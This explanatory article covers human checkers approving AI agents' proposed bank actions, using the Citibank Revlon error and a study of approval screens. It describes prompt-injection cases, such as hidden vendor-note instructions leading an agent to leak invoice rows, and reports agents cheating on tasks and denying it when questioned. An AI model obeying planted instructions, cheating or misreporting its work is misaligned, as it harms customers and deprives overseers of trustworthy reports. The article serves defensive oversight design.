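# What a human checker sees when approving an AI agent's proposed bank action

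## How an agent's proposal reaches a checker

Under maker-checker control, one party (the maker) prepares a bank transaction and a second (the checker) must approve it before it takes effect. Banks also call this the four-eyes principle, and they apply it to payments, changes to customer records and loans. In newer designs the maker is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps by operating other software, while the checker is still a person. The checker rarely watches the agent work, so most of what they know about a proposed action comes from the approval packet, which is everything the bank's system displays about the action before they decide.

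### What the second person is for

The rule guards against error and fraud. A clerk who mistypes an account number may well miss the mistake on rereading, but a colleague who compares the form with the customer's letter has a fair chance of seeing it. A clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice. Bank regulators expect banks to guard against both. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires cross-checking, double signatures and segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Under *Wire Transfers* (2025), an examination guide from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, examiners look at whether different people set up access rights, originate payment orders and approve them. A bank with too few staff for that may rely on substitutes such as dual approvals.

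A wire transfer has to be checked before it is sent because Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settles each one immediately and irrevocably. A bank that sends the wrong wire has to ask the recipient to return the money, as Citibank did in 2020 after mistakenly paying lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon.

The rule assumes that the second person judges independently. Suppose makers get one payment in 100 wrong and checkers miss one error in ten. If the two failures are independent, one payment in 1,000 goes out wrong. More generally, the share of payments that go out wrong is the probability of an error multiplied by the probability that the checker then misses it. A checker who reads only the maker's summary of a letter will miss nearly every error that the summary repeats. If most errors are of that kind, close to one payment in 100 still goes out wrong, despite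 the second approval.

### When the maker is an AI agent

AI in finance is moving from analysis and advice towards preparing orders, initiating payments and updating records, according to *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026). *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, puts adoption in payments at an early stage. PYMNTS, in *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, reported that Singapore's central bank already wants checks, before a payment or trade goes through, on who the agent is, what it may do and how much risk it may take on. The central bank set out this approach in a white paper of 3 July, developed with eight companies, including HSBC and JPMorganChase.

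Part of this problem also exists with human makers, who choose which papers to attach and how to describe them. But an agent can gather the evidence, decide what matters in it, prepare the action and write the case for approval in one run, so a misreading at the start can spread through everything the checker reads. If the agent takes a forged letter for a genuine one, the forger's account number appears in the payment instruction, the summary and the argument for paying. To a busy checker, the agreement between the three looks like corroboration.

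An outsider attempting fraud also no longer needs an accomplice on the staff if text planted in an email or document can steer the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The agent then requests permission to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

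Agents also differ in how far a checker can trust their accounts of their own work. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating on a task is different from misreporting it, but the two went together in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

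### From task to execution

Suppose a dental practice writes to its bank that its landlord has moved to another bank. The practice attaches a letter with the new account number and asks the bank to wire this quarter's rent of $18,400. The bank uses an agent that checks balances, explains transactions, initiates transfers and updates payee details for customers, like the one *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes.

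The agent reads the message and the letter, looks up the landlord's payee record and confirms that the practice has enough money. It then proposes two actions, a change to the payee record and a wire. Each proposal is a structured instruction with fields such as account and amount, and it goes first to control software outside the model. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a design in which this software classifies every proposed action as authorised, denied or in need of approval. A balance lookup would normally be authorised. After a denial, the agent must follow a fixed procedure to stop or escalate, and it may not try again through another tool or another agent. The classification cannot depend on the model's good behaviour, because it has to hold even when the model has obeyed instructions planted in a document.

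*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* classes an executed payment as non-compensable because the bank cannot silently reverse it, so the bank's policy requires the wire to be escalated to a person for approval. The control software halts the agent and saves the state of its run. The approval packet appears at this point, when the agent has finished its case and no money has moved. The wire goes out only if the checker approves, in which case a separate execution service sends it and a log keeps both the proposal and the decision.

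The payee change should require its own approval, even though it moves no money and a clerk can undo it. Once the new account number is in the bank's records, every later payment to the landlord goes to that account.

### What the packet holds

A packet can have four parts. One is the diff, which shows exactly what would change, with old and new values side by side. In the rent case, it would show the landlord's old account number next to the new one, with the wire amount below. The diff should come from the instruction that will actually run. Hossain and colleagues make it a design principle that the reviewer should see the tool, the item and the recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them, not as the agent paraphrased them. Even a correct diff doesn't show who owns the new account.

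Source evidence means the original documents and records that the proposal is based on, rather than the agent's summary of them. Here it is the practice's message, the landlord's letter and perhaps the lease. A checker who opens the letter may notice that its letterhead differs from the one on last year's correspondence. If the letter is a good forgery, reading it only confirms that the agent copied the forger's number accurately. The agent may also have left something out, such as an earlier email from the landlord with different details.

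A risk flag is a warning that a rule or model attaches to a proposal. Several flags would come from the controls that the FDIC lists for wires, which include dollar limits, restrictions on the time of day and the recipient's country, and procedures for new beneficiaries. The rent payment should raise a flag for a first payment to an unfamiliar account, but it will do so only if the rule checks the account number itself. If the rule uses a label that the agent filled in, and the agent entered "existing payee", no flag appears.

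The rationale is the agent's written account of why the checker should approve. For the rent payment, the agent might write that the landlord has confirmed its new account, the amount matches the lease, and the practice has sufficient funds. The checker can easily test the amount and the funds against records. The claim about the new account is the one that matters, and "confirmed" may mean only that the agent read the letter. Experiments can measure how far a fluent rationale like this persuades people beyond what its evidence supports.

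### An independent data view and action binding

An independent data view is information the checker gets from a system or person that the agent did not choose, summarise or write to. In the rent case, an employee could phone the landlord on a number the bank held before the message arrived. The FDIC includes such callbacks among the security procedures for wire customers. Similarly, it says reconciliation, the matching of payments against records, should draw on sources "not generated from the same systems".

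Write access is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook. If the agent updates the landlord's payee record and then proposes the wire, a screen that compares the two will show a match because the agent supplied both numbers. After the agent's edit, the payee record is no longer an independent source for checking the wire.

Action binding is a technical guarantee that the bank executes exactly the action the checker saw. If anything changes, the approval is void. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a banking version in which the client is the approver. The client reviews the payment in the bank's own trusted interface, and the approval covers the account, payee, amount, currency, execution date and the conditions under which it stays valid. Before committing the payment, the execution service checks it against the approved details and conditions and against current policy. New details need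 a new approval, and the agent has no credential that would let it skip this step.

Payments law already has a similar rule for customers. Under Article 5 of the EU's *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must know the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment is specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and to the named payees, so the wording alone does not fix how much each payee receives. A bank that binds its checkers' approvals must also choose which fields to include. Binding does not protect against a checker who approves a forger's account number, because the approval is then valid for a payment to that account.

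### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, which is roughly how Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, uses the term. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available information. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The narrower definition is useful here because it depends on what the checker can see. A checker who has the landlord's real account details on screen and still follows the agent shows automation bias. A checker who sees only the agent's rationale and approves a bad payment because of it has also overrelied, but had no other information to consider. Better training might help the first checker, but the second needs a packet that includes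 other information.

Bankers also worry that reviewers will stop looking. American Banker's June 2026 article *Another potential AI problem* describes this as automation complacency, in which people come to trust a system that is usually right and so miss its errors. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," said Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business. Leigh Coney, a consultant at WorkWise Solutions, argued that expertise can make the problem worse, because output with the expected structure and a professional tone looks acceptable to experts before they analyze it more deeply. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said of the improved output, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should."

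The article also cites a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. Misaligned incentives came second with 27%. These are opinions about risk, not measurements of how often bank reviewers miss errors. Hall pointed out that review can also take too long. If an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them, the bank might have done better without the agent.

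### Two rates at once

A screen can therefore fail by leading reviewers to approve unsafe proposals or to reject sound ones, so measuring it takes two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of proposals that should be refused but are approved. The legitimate approval rate is the share of sound proposals that reviewers approve. Hossain and colleagues report both, because a screen can lower unsafe approvals by making reviewers reject everything.

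Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when bad proposals are rare. Take a team that receives 1,000 sound proposals and 10 unsafe ones, with invented results for two screens and two extreme habits:

| | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Unsafe actions executed | Sound proposals refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
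| Screen A | 50% | 98% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |
| Screen B | 20% | 90% | 2 | 100 | 89.9% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The checker who approves everything has the highest accuracy but catches no unsafe actions. With screen B, checkers stop three more unsafe actions than with screen A, but they also reject 80 more sound ones. A bank might accept that trade-off for wires, which it cannot recall, but not for postal address changes, which it can correct the next day.

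The unsafe approval rate is hard to observe outside an experiment, because a bad payment that nobody noticed is recorded as an ordinary approval. In American Banker, Coney advises planting known errors in the agent's output from time to time and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a partial solution, since the count covers only the kinds of error that somebody at the bank thought to plant.

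## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment: what three approvers saw

Banks seldom publish what their reviewers saw when they approved a bad payment. Citibank's mistake of 11 August 2020 is an exception, because the bank sued to get the money back and the case went to trial. Judge Jesse Furman set out the facts in a February 2021 ruling that let the lenders keep the money. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) overturned that ruling on appeal but repeats Furman's account almost word for word.

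Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them another $893,944,008.52 as well. Three people had reviewed and approved the transaction, and all three knew that the larger sum was supposed to stay inside the bank.

### A small payment entered as a large one

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. Citibank acted as their agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. The principal, the sum borrowed, was not due until September 2023. In August 2020 a few of the lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed them the interest that had built up, and for administrative convenience it decided to pay interest to all the other lenders on the same day. No lender was supposed to receive any principal in cash.

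Citibank managed its loans in a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to carry out this transaction was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. That triggered an interest payment to every lender. It also generated a principal repayment of about $894 million, which staff had to divert to a "wash account", an internal account for bookkeeping entries that move no cash. The bank could then rebuild the loan in its records without the lenders who had left.

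So even a correct entry included a huge repayment that nobody wanted, plus an exception to stop the money from leaving the bank. Most Flexcube payments went to outside parties, and the program sent money out by default. To override that default, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, according to the bank's manual as described in BTW Media's account, which draws on the court record. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL.

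The entry looked complete, although two settings, FRONT and FUND, were missing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which reproduced the screenshot from Furman's ruling, points out that the entry clearly directs principal to an internal ledger account and overwrites the default settlement instruction. It calls the two missing settings "cryptic additions". A reader couldn't tell from their names that they help decide where the principal goes.

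### Maker, checker and approver

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" review because a third person, the approver, checked the work of the maker and the checker. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian technology company, and handled only Citibank matters. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

The team learned of the transaction at around 4 p.m., with an instruction to "pay the Principal to the Wash Account". Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54. Between about 5:15 and 5:45, the maker built the entry, believing that the PRINCIPAL field alone would keep the principal in the bank. In an email to the checker, the maker described the transaction as sending the principal to the wash account and the interest to the lenders' deposit accounts. This description matched the instruction and the maker's intent, but not what Flexcube was about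 to do.

The checker reviewed the entry itself. The checker had the same belief about the PRINCIPAL field, found the wash account where they expected it from the email, and asked Fratta to review the screenshots. Fratta had the least direct view of the three, since he was looking at screenshots of settings that two colleagues had already accepted. He replied that the entry looked good and that principal was going to wash.

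By then the phrase had appeared in the instruction, the maker's email and the approver's reply, first as an order, then as a report and finally as a confirmation. It sounded better established each time, although nobody had added any evidence about where the money would go.

Before releasing the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that the account was a wire account and that funds would leave the bank. The warning did not give an amount or distinguish principal from interest. The checker expected $7.8 million of interest to leave the bank, and the warning was consistent with that. The checker accepted it, and shortly after 6 p.m. the money went to 315 lender accounts.

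### Why the third reviewer added so little

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the expected gains from adding independent reviewers. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two working independently should find 91%, and three should find 97.3%. Those gains depend on the inspectors missing different faults. At Citibank, all three reviewers approved the payment because they held the same false belief about one field, and a fourth colleague from the same team might well have held it too.

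Hospitals have a similar problem with medication. Many require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, something the first nurse said or did shaped what the second one looked for. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's verification. The equivalent for Fratta would have been to work out from the instruction how much money should leave the bank before looking at the entry.

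*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants searched 320 images for a rare letter E, a task modelled on reading mammograms. Some worked alone. Others worked second in a pair and saw marks that they believed a partner had made. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the images but missing from the last quarter, leaving nine targets unmarked. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors, 7.0 seconds against 8.9. Yet in the last quarter the pairs found an average of 6.1 of the nine targets, while people working alone found 3.2. In a separate experiment, pairs who could not see each other's marks did about as well.

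Seeing a colleague's work therefore does not make a second check worthless. But Cymek's second inspectors could examine the whole image themselves, while Citibank's reviewers had to infer the outcome from the settings they saw. Cymek's scripted partner also never marked anything falsely, so the second inspectors only had to notice what the partner had left out. Citibank's reviewers needed to doubt an assertion, "Principal to wash", that they all thought the screen proved.

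### Which data would have exposed the error

Much of what the three people relied on would have looked the same if the maker had filled in every field correctly:

| What a reviewer could look at | If the entry had been right | In the actual entry | Visible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL field | Wash account | Wash account | Yes |
| Emailed summary | Principal to wash | Principal to wash | Yes |
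| Final warning | Funds will leave the bank | Funds will leave the bank | Yes |
| FRONT and FUND fields | Wash account | Left at the default | Yes |
| Total leaving the bank | About $7.8 million | About $901.7 million | No |

A checker cannot tell a correct payment from a mistaken one using information that is identical in both. The FRONT and FUND fields did differ, but only someone who knew the three-field rule could use the difference. The reviewers could have spotted the error from the total leaving the bank without knowing that rule, because all three knew what the total should be and the actual figure was more than 100 times larger.

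BTW Media argues for also comparing the cash Revlon had sent with the cash about to go out. Revlon had supplied only the interest, so the principal had to come from Citibank's own funds. A simple limit on payment size would work less well, because a bank that services large loans sends large sums every day. A mismatch of almost $894 million between money in and money out is suspicious whatever the size of the loan. Revlon's deposit also comes close to an independent data view, because the maker played no part in it. BTW Media recommends that the system block such a payment until someone documents an exception, because a hurried reviewer can click through a warning. The claim that this block would have worked is inferred from the court record, but the inference is strong because the two sums were so far apart.

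Seeing the amount alone might not have been enough to reveal the mistake. At 6:53 that evening, the maker looked at records of the completed transaction, which listed both the interest and the principal as paid. The maker thought this meant the principal had been paid into the wash account. A figure of $894 million next to the word "paid" would fit that reading. A line stating that $894 million had gone to lenders outside the bank would have been much harder to misread.

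The next morning, the checker reviewed the previous day's work, saw that the principal had gone out, and alerted Fratta at 9:37. Fratta had given the final approval but still did not know how much he had approved. Banking Dive reported from the trial that at 9:51, nearly 16 hours after the wires left, he wrote "Oh my" in a chat and asked whether the money had gone to all the lenders, and "How much was the overpayment?"

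The checker missed the mistake when reviewing settings for a planned payment, but caught it the next day when reviewing payments the bank had made. Such reconciliation can provide a late, independent check even when the same person does it. It is far from foolproof, as the maker's misreading at 6:53 shows, and it comes too late to stop a wire. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 that afternoon. By late February 2021 it had recovered $389.8 million, and the lenders still held $504.2 million.

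### A false belief or a bad screen

The case supports two diagnoses with different remedies. The first is that the staff did not know how their software worked and did not follow the rule in its manual. Citibank took this view in an August 2020 court filing, reported by Banking Dive at the time, which said that an employee had selected the wrong system options and that the colleagues meant to catch such mistakes had failed to notice. Fratta at first suspected a technical failure, but later testified that he had come to accept human error as the cause and that "I was one of the humans responsible for the error". On this account, the bank needed to teach its staff about three fields in the software.

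Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on software design, disagrees. It argues that if three experienced employees expect the software to do one thing and it does another, the design has caused the human error. The screen showed the settings but not their effects, which the reviewers had to work out themselves.

The agreement among the three approvers is weaker evidence against the screen than Forrester suggests. They worked together and could have picked up the same shortcut from one another, so they don't count as three independent cases of the screen misleading someone. The public record also doesn't include the training histories that would show whether the team had ever learned the rule. In its annual filing, Zacks reported, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, blamed human error at the bank and at a vendor, as well as limitations in the loan-processing systems. An internal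 analysis then strengthened the case for upgrading loan operations, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul*. The software dated from 1997, and the bank had already decided to replace it.

A line in the approval packet giving the payment's amount and destination would catch more errors than training would. Training would correct one false belief, for as long as people remembered the rule between uses. It would help less when a maker knows the rule but skips a field by accident, because the checker would still have to spot an untouched setting on a crowded screen. The added line would expose both the slip and the false belief, along with mistakes that nobody had thought to put in a manual.

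A line stating the payment's result would also suit the checker's job better. The maker has to know which fields produce which result, but the checker has to know whether the bank wants that result. A screen of raw settings forces the checker to repeat the maker's reasoning, including any mistake in it. The display therefore explains the second and third reviewers' errors better than a lack of training does, even if training might have been enough for the first. Whether busy reviewers would act on a clearer line is a separate question, which researchers have since tested with screens that state consequences.

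### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of the Financial Times report that revealed the error in February 2025, traces it to a workaround. In mid-March a filter for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments totalling $280 to the customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

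A second official, assigned to check the entry before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, also missed the error. The report describes the employee's entry screen but not what the second official saw. If it was the same field, both of them could see the wrong amount. People are poor at judging long numbers at a glance, and a checker who sees only the proposed amount has to remember what it should have been. Showing the original $280 payment next to the new figure would have removed both difficulties.

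In another near miss at Citigroup, the wrong number must have been on the maker's screen. According to The Washington Times (2025), an employee pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount, creating a transfer of about $6 billion, more than 1,000 times the intended sum. The bank discovered it the next business day. A screen can therefore show an action's effect and still fail to prevent a mistake if it gives the reader nothing to compare that effect with.

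A third employee caught the $81 trillion credit 90 minutes after it posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The entry had changed those balances, so this employee was looking at its consequences, much as the Revlon checker was the morning after. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. It said its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the bank also said a payment that large could not have gone through anyway. The credit was an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, which the bank could undo by itself. A check after the event may be good enough for that kind of action.

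An internal report counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive figures exist for the industry. Citigroup's counts show that some very large errors get past a second reviewer, but not how often reviewers fail, because they leave out errors that a checker stopped before processing.

### From human makers to AI agents

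No AI was involved in the Revlon error, but an agent could make a similar one. Asked to pay the interest and keep the principal in the bank, it might set only one field and write in its rationale that the principal is going to the wash account. The rationale would describe what the agent intended, as the maker's email did, and the checker would see a matching entry on the screen. Having the bank's own system calculate the amount and destination would help equally whether the maker is a person or an agent.

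The case also shows that a useful diff has to show what happens to the money, so the system must work out the result before anyone approves the action. A diff based only on the instruction that Flexcube would run would have correctly shown the PRINCIPAL field changing from its default to the wash account, and would have reassured everyone. Action binding has the same weakness if it covers only settings, since Flexcube ran exactly the settings that three people had approved. If the approval had been valid only for a total of $7.8 million to the lenders, a final comparison with the outgoing wires would have stopped the payment.

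Other features of the case may not apply to AI agents. An agent can consult the manual every time it runs, and might have set all three fields. If it did misunderstand the rule, it could repeat the mistake in every similar transaction before anyone noticed. Fratta shared the misunderstanding behind the payment he approved. An agent's checker might not, but might also know too little about the software to recognise the mistake. The Revlon case also doesn't show how reviewers respond to fluent rationales, because the text that reassured these reviewers was only a few words long.

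Everyone involved at Citibank was also trying to carry out a genuine instruction, so a screen showing the payment's effects would have revealed that the software was about to do something they didn't want. Such a screen wouldn't expose a forged instruction, like a fake letter about the dental practice's landlord, because the software would be doing what the approver wanted.

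## Four approval screens compared in one experiment

A line saying where Citibank's money was about to go could have stopped the Revlon payment only if a busy reviewer had read it and acted on it. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment on a screen that states an action's consequence directly above the decision buttons. Eighty people each used one of four screens to approve or refuse actions proposed by an office agent. Those using the screen with the least detail approved 55.0% of the unsafe proposals, compared with 24.2% for those using the consequence screen. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, so the results apply to bank payments only by analogy.

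### An action that looks permitted

Cases like the earlier invoice example motivated the experiment. In that example, an agent fills a file for an auditor with raw invoice rows, although the user allowed only summary totals. The request lists a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an unremarkable file, report.csv, but the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier, break the user's rule.

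Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation: a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposal to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, is visible in the proposal itself. The dental practice's rent payment would be a cumulative violation if the agent had changed the landlord's account number an hour before proposing the wire.

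More careful reading doesn't help when the decisive fact is missing from the screen. AI judges have the same limit. *Same Action, Different Justification*, a benchmark study, used matched pairs of runs that ended in the same action, but only one run in each pair reached it through authorised steps. Judges that saw only the tool, the target and the parameters scored near zero on pairs where the difference depended on the scope of delegated authority or on whether the chain of authority was valid.

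### Four ways to show the same request

The first screen gave only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, which are the values the agent passes to a tool, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every recorded event in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the action.

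The two simpler screens resemble prompts that people already complain about. Among 290 user reports about agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Four principles shaped the ledger:

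- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The system checks again if the tool, file or recipient changes after the review.
- Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter to it.
- Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

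In the invoice case, the screen shows the restriction at the top, followed by the file's history and the details of the pending transfer. Just above the buttons, it says "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the proposed send would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the two log entries that support these statements. One of them, which records that the agent selected raw rows, also appears in the chronological log, but there the reviewer has to work out its connection to the attachment.

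The researchers deliberately left out of the ledger any verdict on whether the transfer was a violation. The log had no verdict, so including one in the ledger would have given one group more information than the other. The comparison between these two screens therefore tests only how the facts are organised.

### How the ledger traces a file's ancestry

The consequence statement comes from a monitor, a program that records the agent's tool calls and their effects and never reads the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor assumes that anything among the inputs may have ended up in it. If L(z) is the set of all sources from which an item z descends, and the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is

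L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs, even those the agent copied nothing from. An agent can't remove the link to the raw invoice rows by reformatting them or passing them through a second file.

This caution can also flag a correct file of totals, because the agent has to read the raw rows to add them up. Ancestry alone doesn't show whether a file is the one the user wanted or the one the user prohibited, so the monitor must also check how the agent derived it. Security researchers call the wider problem label creep. Once a system marks information as sensitive, it also marks everything that draws on that information. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks and found that connecting agents more directly slows the spread of such labels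 but can't prevent it. Systems also need rules for removing labels, such as one that lets totals leave when rows may not. Almost every bank payment draws on confidential customer data, so without such rules almost every packet would carry the same notice, and checkers would soon stop reading it.

Before an action with outside effects, the monitor works out what the action would do and returns one of three verdicts. It first checks whether the history it needs is complete and returns "unknown" if it isn't, so a gap it detects can't lead to "allowed". If the history is complete, it returns "violation" when the projected effect breaks the user's restriction and "allowed" otherwise. The bank can also tell from an "unknown", but not from a "violation", that somebody should look for the missing evidence.

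### What the reviewers approved

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged six unsafe and six sound proposals, for a total of 960 decisions. The agents' workflows had up to 12 steps. Volunteers also answered comprehension questions, stated their confidence and rated their workload.

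| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Each step reduced the number of unsafe proposals people approved, but also slightly reduced the number of sound ones they approved. Even with the ledger, people approved 29 of 120 unsafe proposals, although the screen showed both the restriction and the consequence.

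A separate experiment offers a rough check on the figures for the simpler screens. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action saw a plain description that included the data, recipient or amount. They approved 40.3% of the out-of-scope actions, close to the 43.3% for the exact-arguments screen. The rate ranged from 20.6% for a public post about the user's travels to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so averages like these depend heavily on which out-of-scope actions the researchers choose.

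Yan also tried a lower-effort way of getting people to think about consequences. Another group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions that came back to them. People can't tell from a category like "spend money" whether a particular purchase fits the task. The ledger is more specific because it shows the effect of one action next to the user's own restriction.

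### More information or better organisation

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points between the short description and the ledger. About 22.5 of those points came from adding information, up to and including the full log, and 8.3 from reorganising it. The evidence for the larger gain is stronger, but the log screen introduced the user's restriction and the event history together, so either might account for the improvement over the exact arguments. The restriction could matter a great deal, since a reviewer who doesn't know that the auditor may receive only totals has little reason to object to sending the rows.

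The gain from organisation may not be real. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow, the order of the trials and differences among participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points, which would prevent about three fifths of the unsafe approvals that occur with the log, to an increase of 3.8 points. Under their model, the true effect has a 95% probability of lying in that range. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, the chance that the ledger helps at all is around nine in ten. The range is wide because each screen had only 20 users, and 12 decisions by one person provide less information than single decisions by 12 people. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it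 exploratory.

The effect on legitimate proposals is just as unclear. The adjusted difference in their approval rate is -1.7 points, with an interval from -10.9 to 7.5, so checkers might reject noticeably more legitimate proposals with the ledger than with the log.

The evidence for the ledger is somewhat stronger on time. Its users took 5.4 seconds less at the median than readers of the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Speed alone would be a doubtful benefit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports Microsoft's studies of agent logs, found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In this experiment, the ledger's users judged their own reliability slightly better than the log's users did. Their Brier score was 0.143 against 0.164. The score measures the squared gap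 between stated confidence and the actual result, so lower is better.

The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a link across several steps. Users approved 7 of 30 such proposals on each screen. A bank might see this kind of violation if an agent took an account number from a forged letter, saved it to a payee record, copied it into a payment template and a week later proposed a wire from that template. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Their figures only weakly support that explanation. Log users approved 23.3% of these proposals, compared with 32.5% of unsafe proposals overall, so the ledger had less room to improve on them. With 30 decisions per screen, one or two different answers would also have changed the comparison.

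### A day with 400 proposals

Imagine a bank team that reviews 400 proposals a day, of which 1% are bad. That makes 4 bad proposals and 396 sound ones. If the rates and median times from the experiment applied unchanged, the day would go like this:

| Screen | Bad proposals approved | Sound proposals refused | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 2.2 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Exact arguments | 1.7 | 40 | 2.6 |
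| Chronological log | 1.3 | 50 | 4.3 |
| Ledger | 1.0 | 56 | 3.7 |

With the short description, checkers would approve 2.2 of the 4 bad proposals (55.0%), wrongly refuse 33 of the 396 good ones (8.3%), and spend 1.8 hours on 400 reviews at 16.3 seconds each. The hours are probably too low for every screen because they are based on median review times, and a few long reviews raise the average without changing the median.

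Replacing the short description with the ledger would stop 1.2 more bad actions a day, but the team would also refuse 23 more sound proposals and spend 1.9 more hours reviewing. That is about 19 needless refusals and an hour and a half of reading for each extra bad action stopped. If each needless refusal takes ten minutes to sort out, stopping one more bad action takes a little under five hours of staff time. A bank would gladly spend that time to stop an $18,400 wire to a forger.

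The table also shows that a refusal is much less likely to be correct when bad proposals are rare. In the experiment, 84% of the refusals made with the ledger were correct, but in this imagined bank, checkers using the ledger would refuse 59 proposals a day and only 3 of those refusals would be correct. With the short description, about one refusal in 20 would also be correct. Customers and colleagues would complain about the incorrect refusals, and checkers would probably respond by refusing less often.

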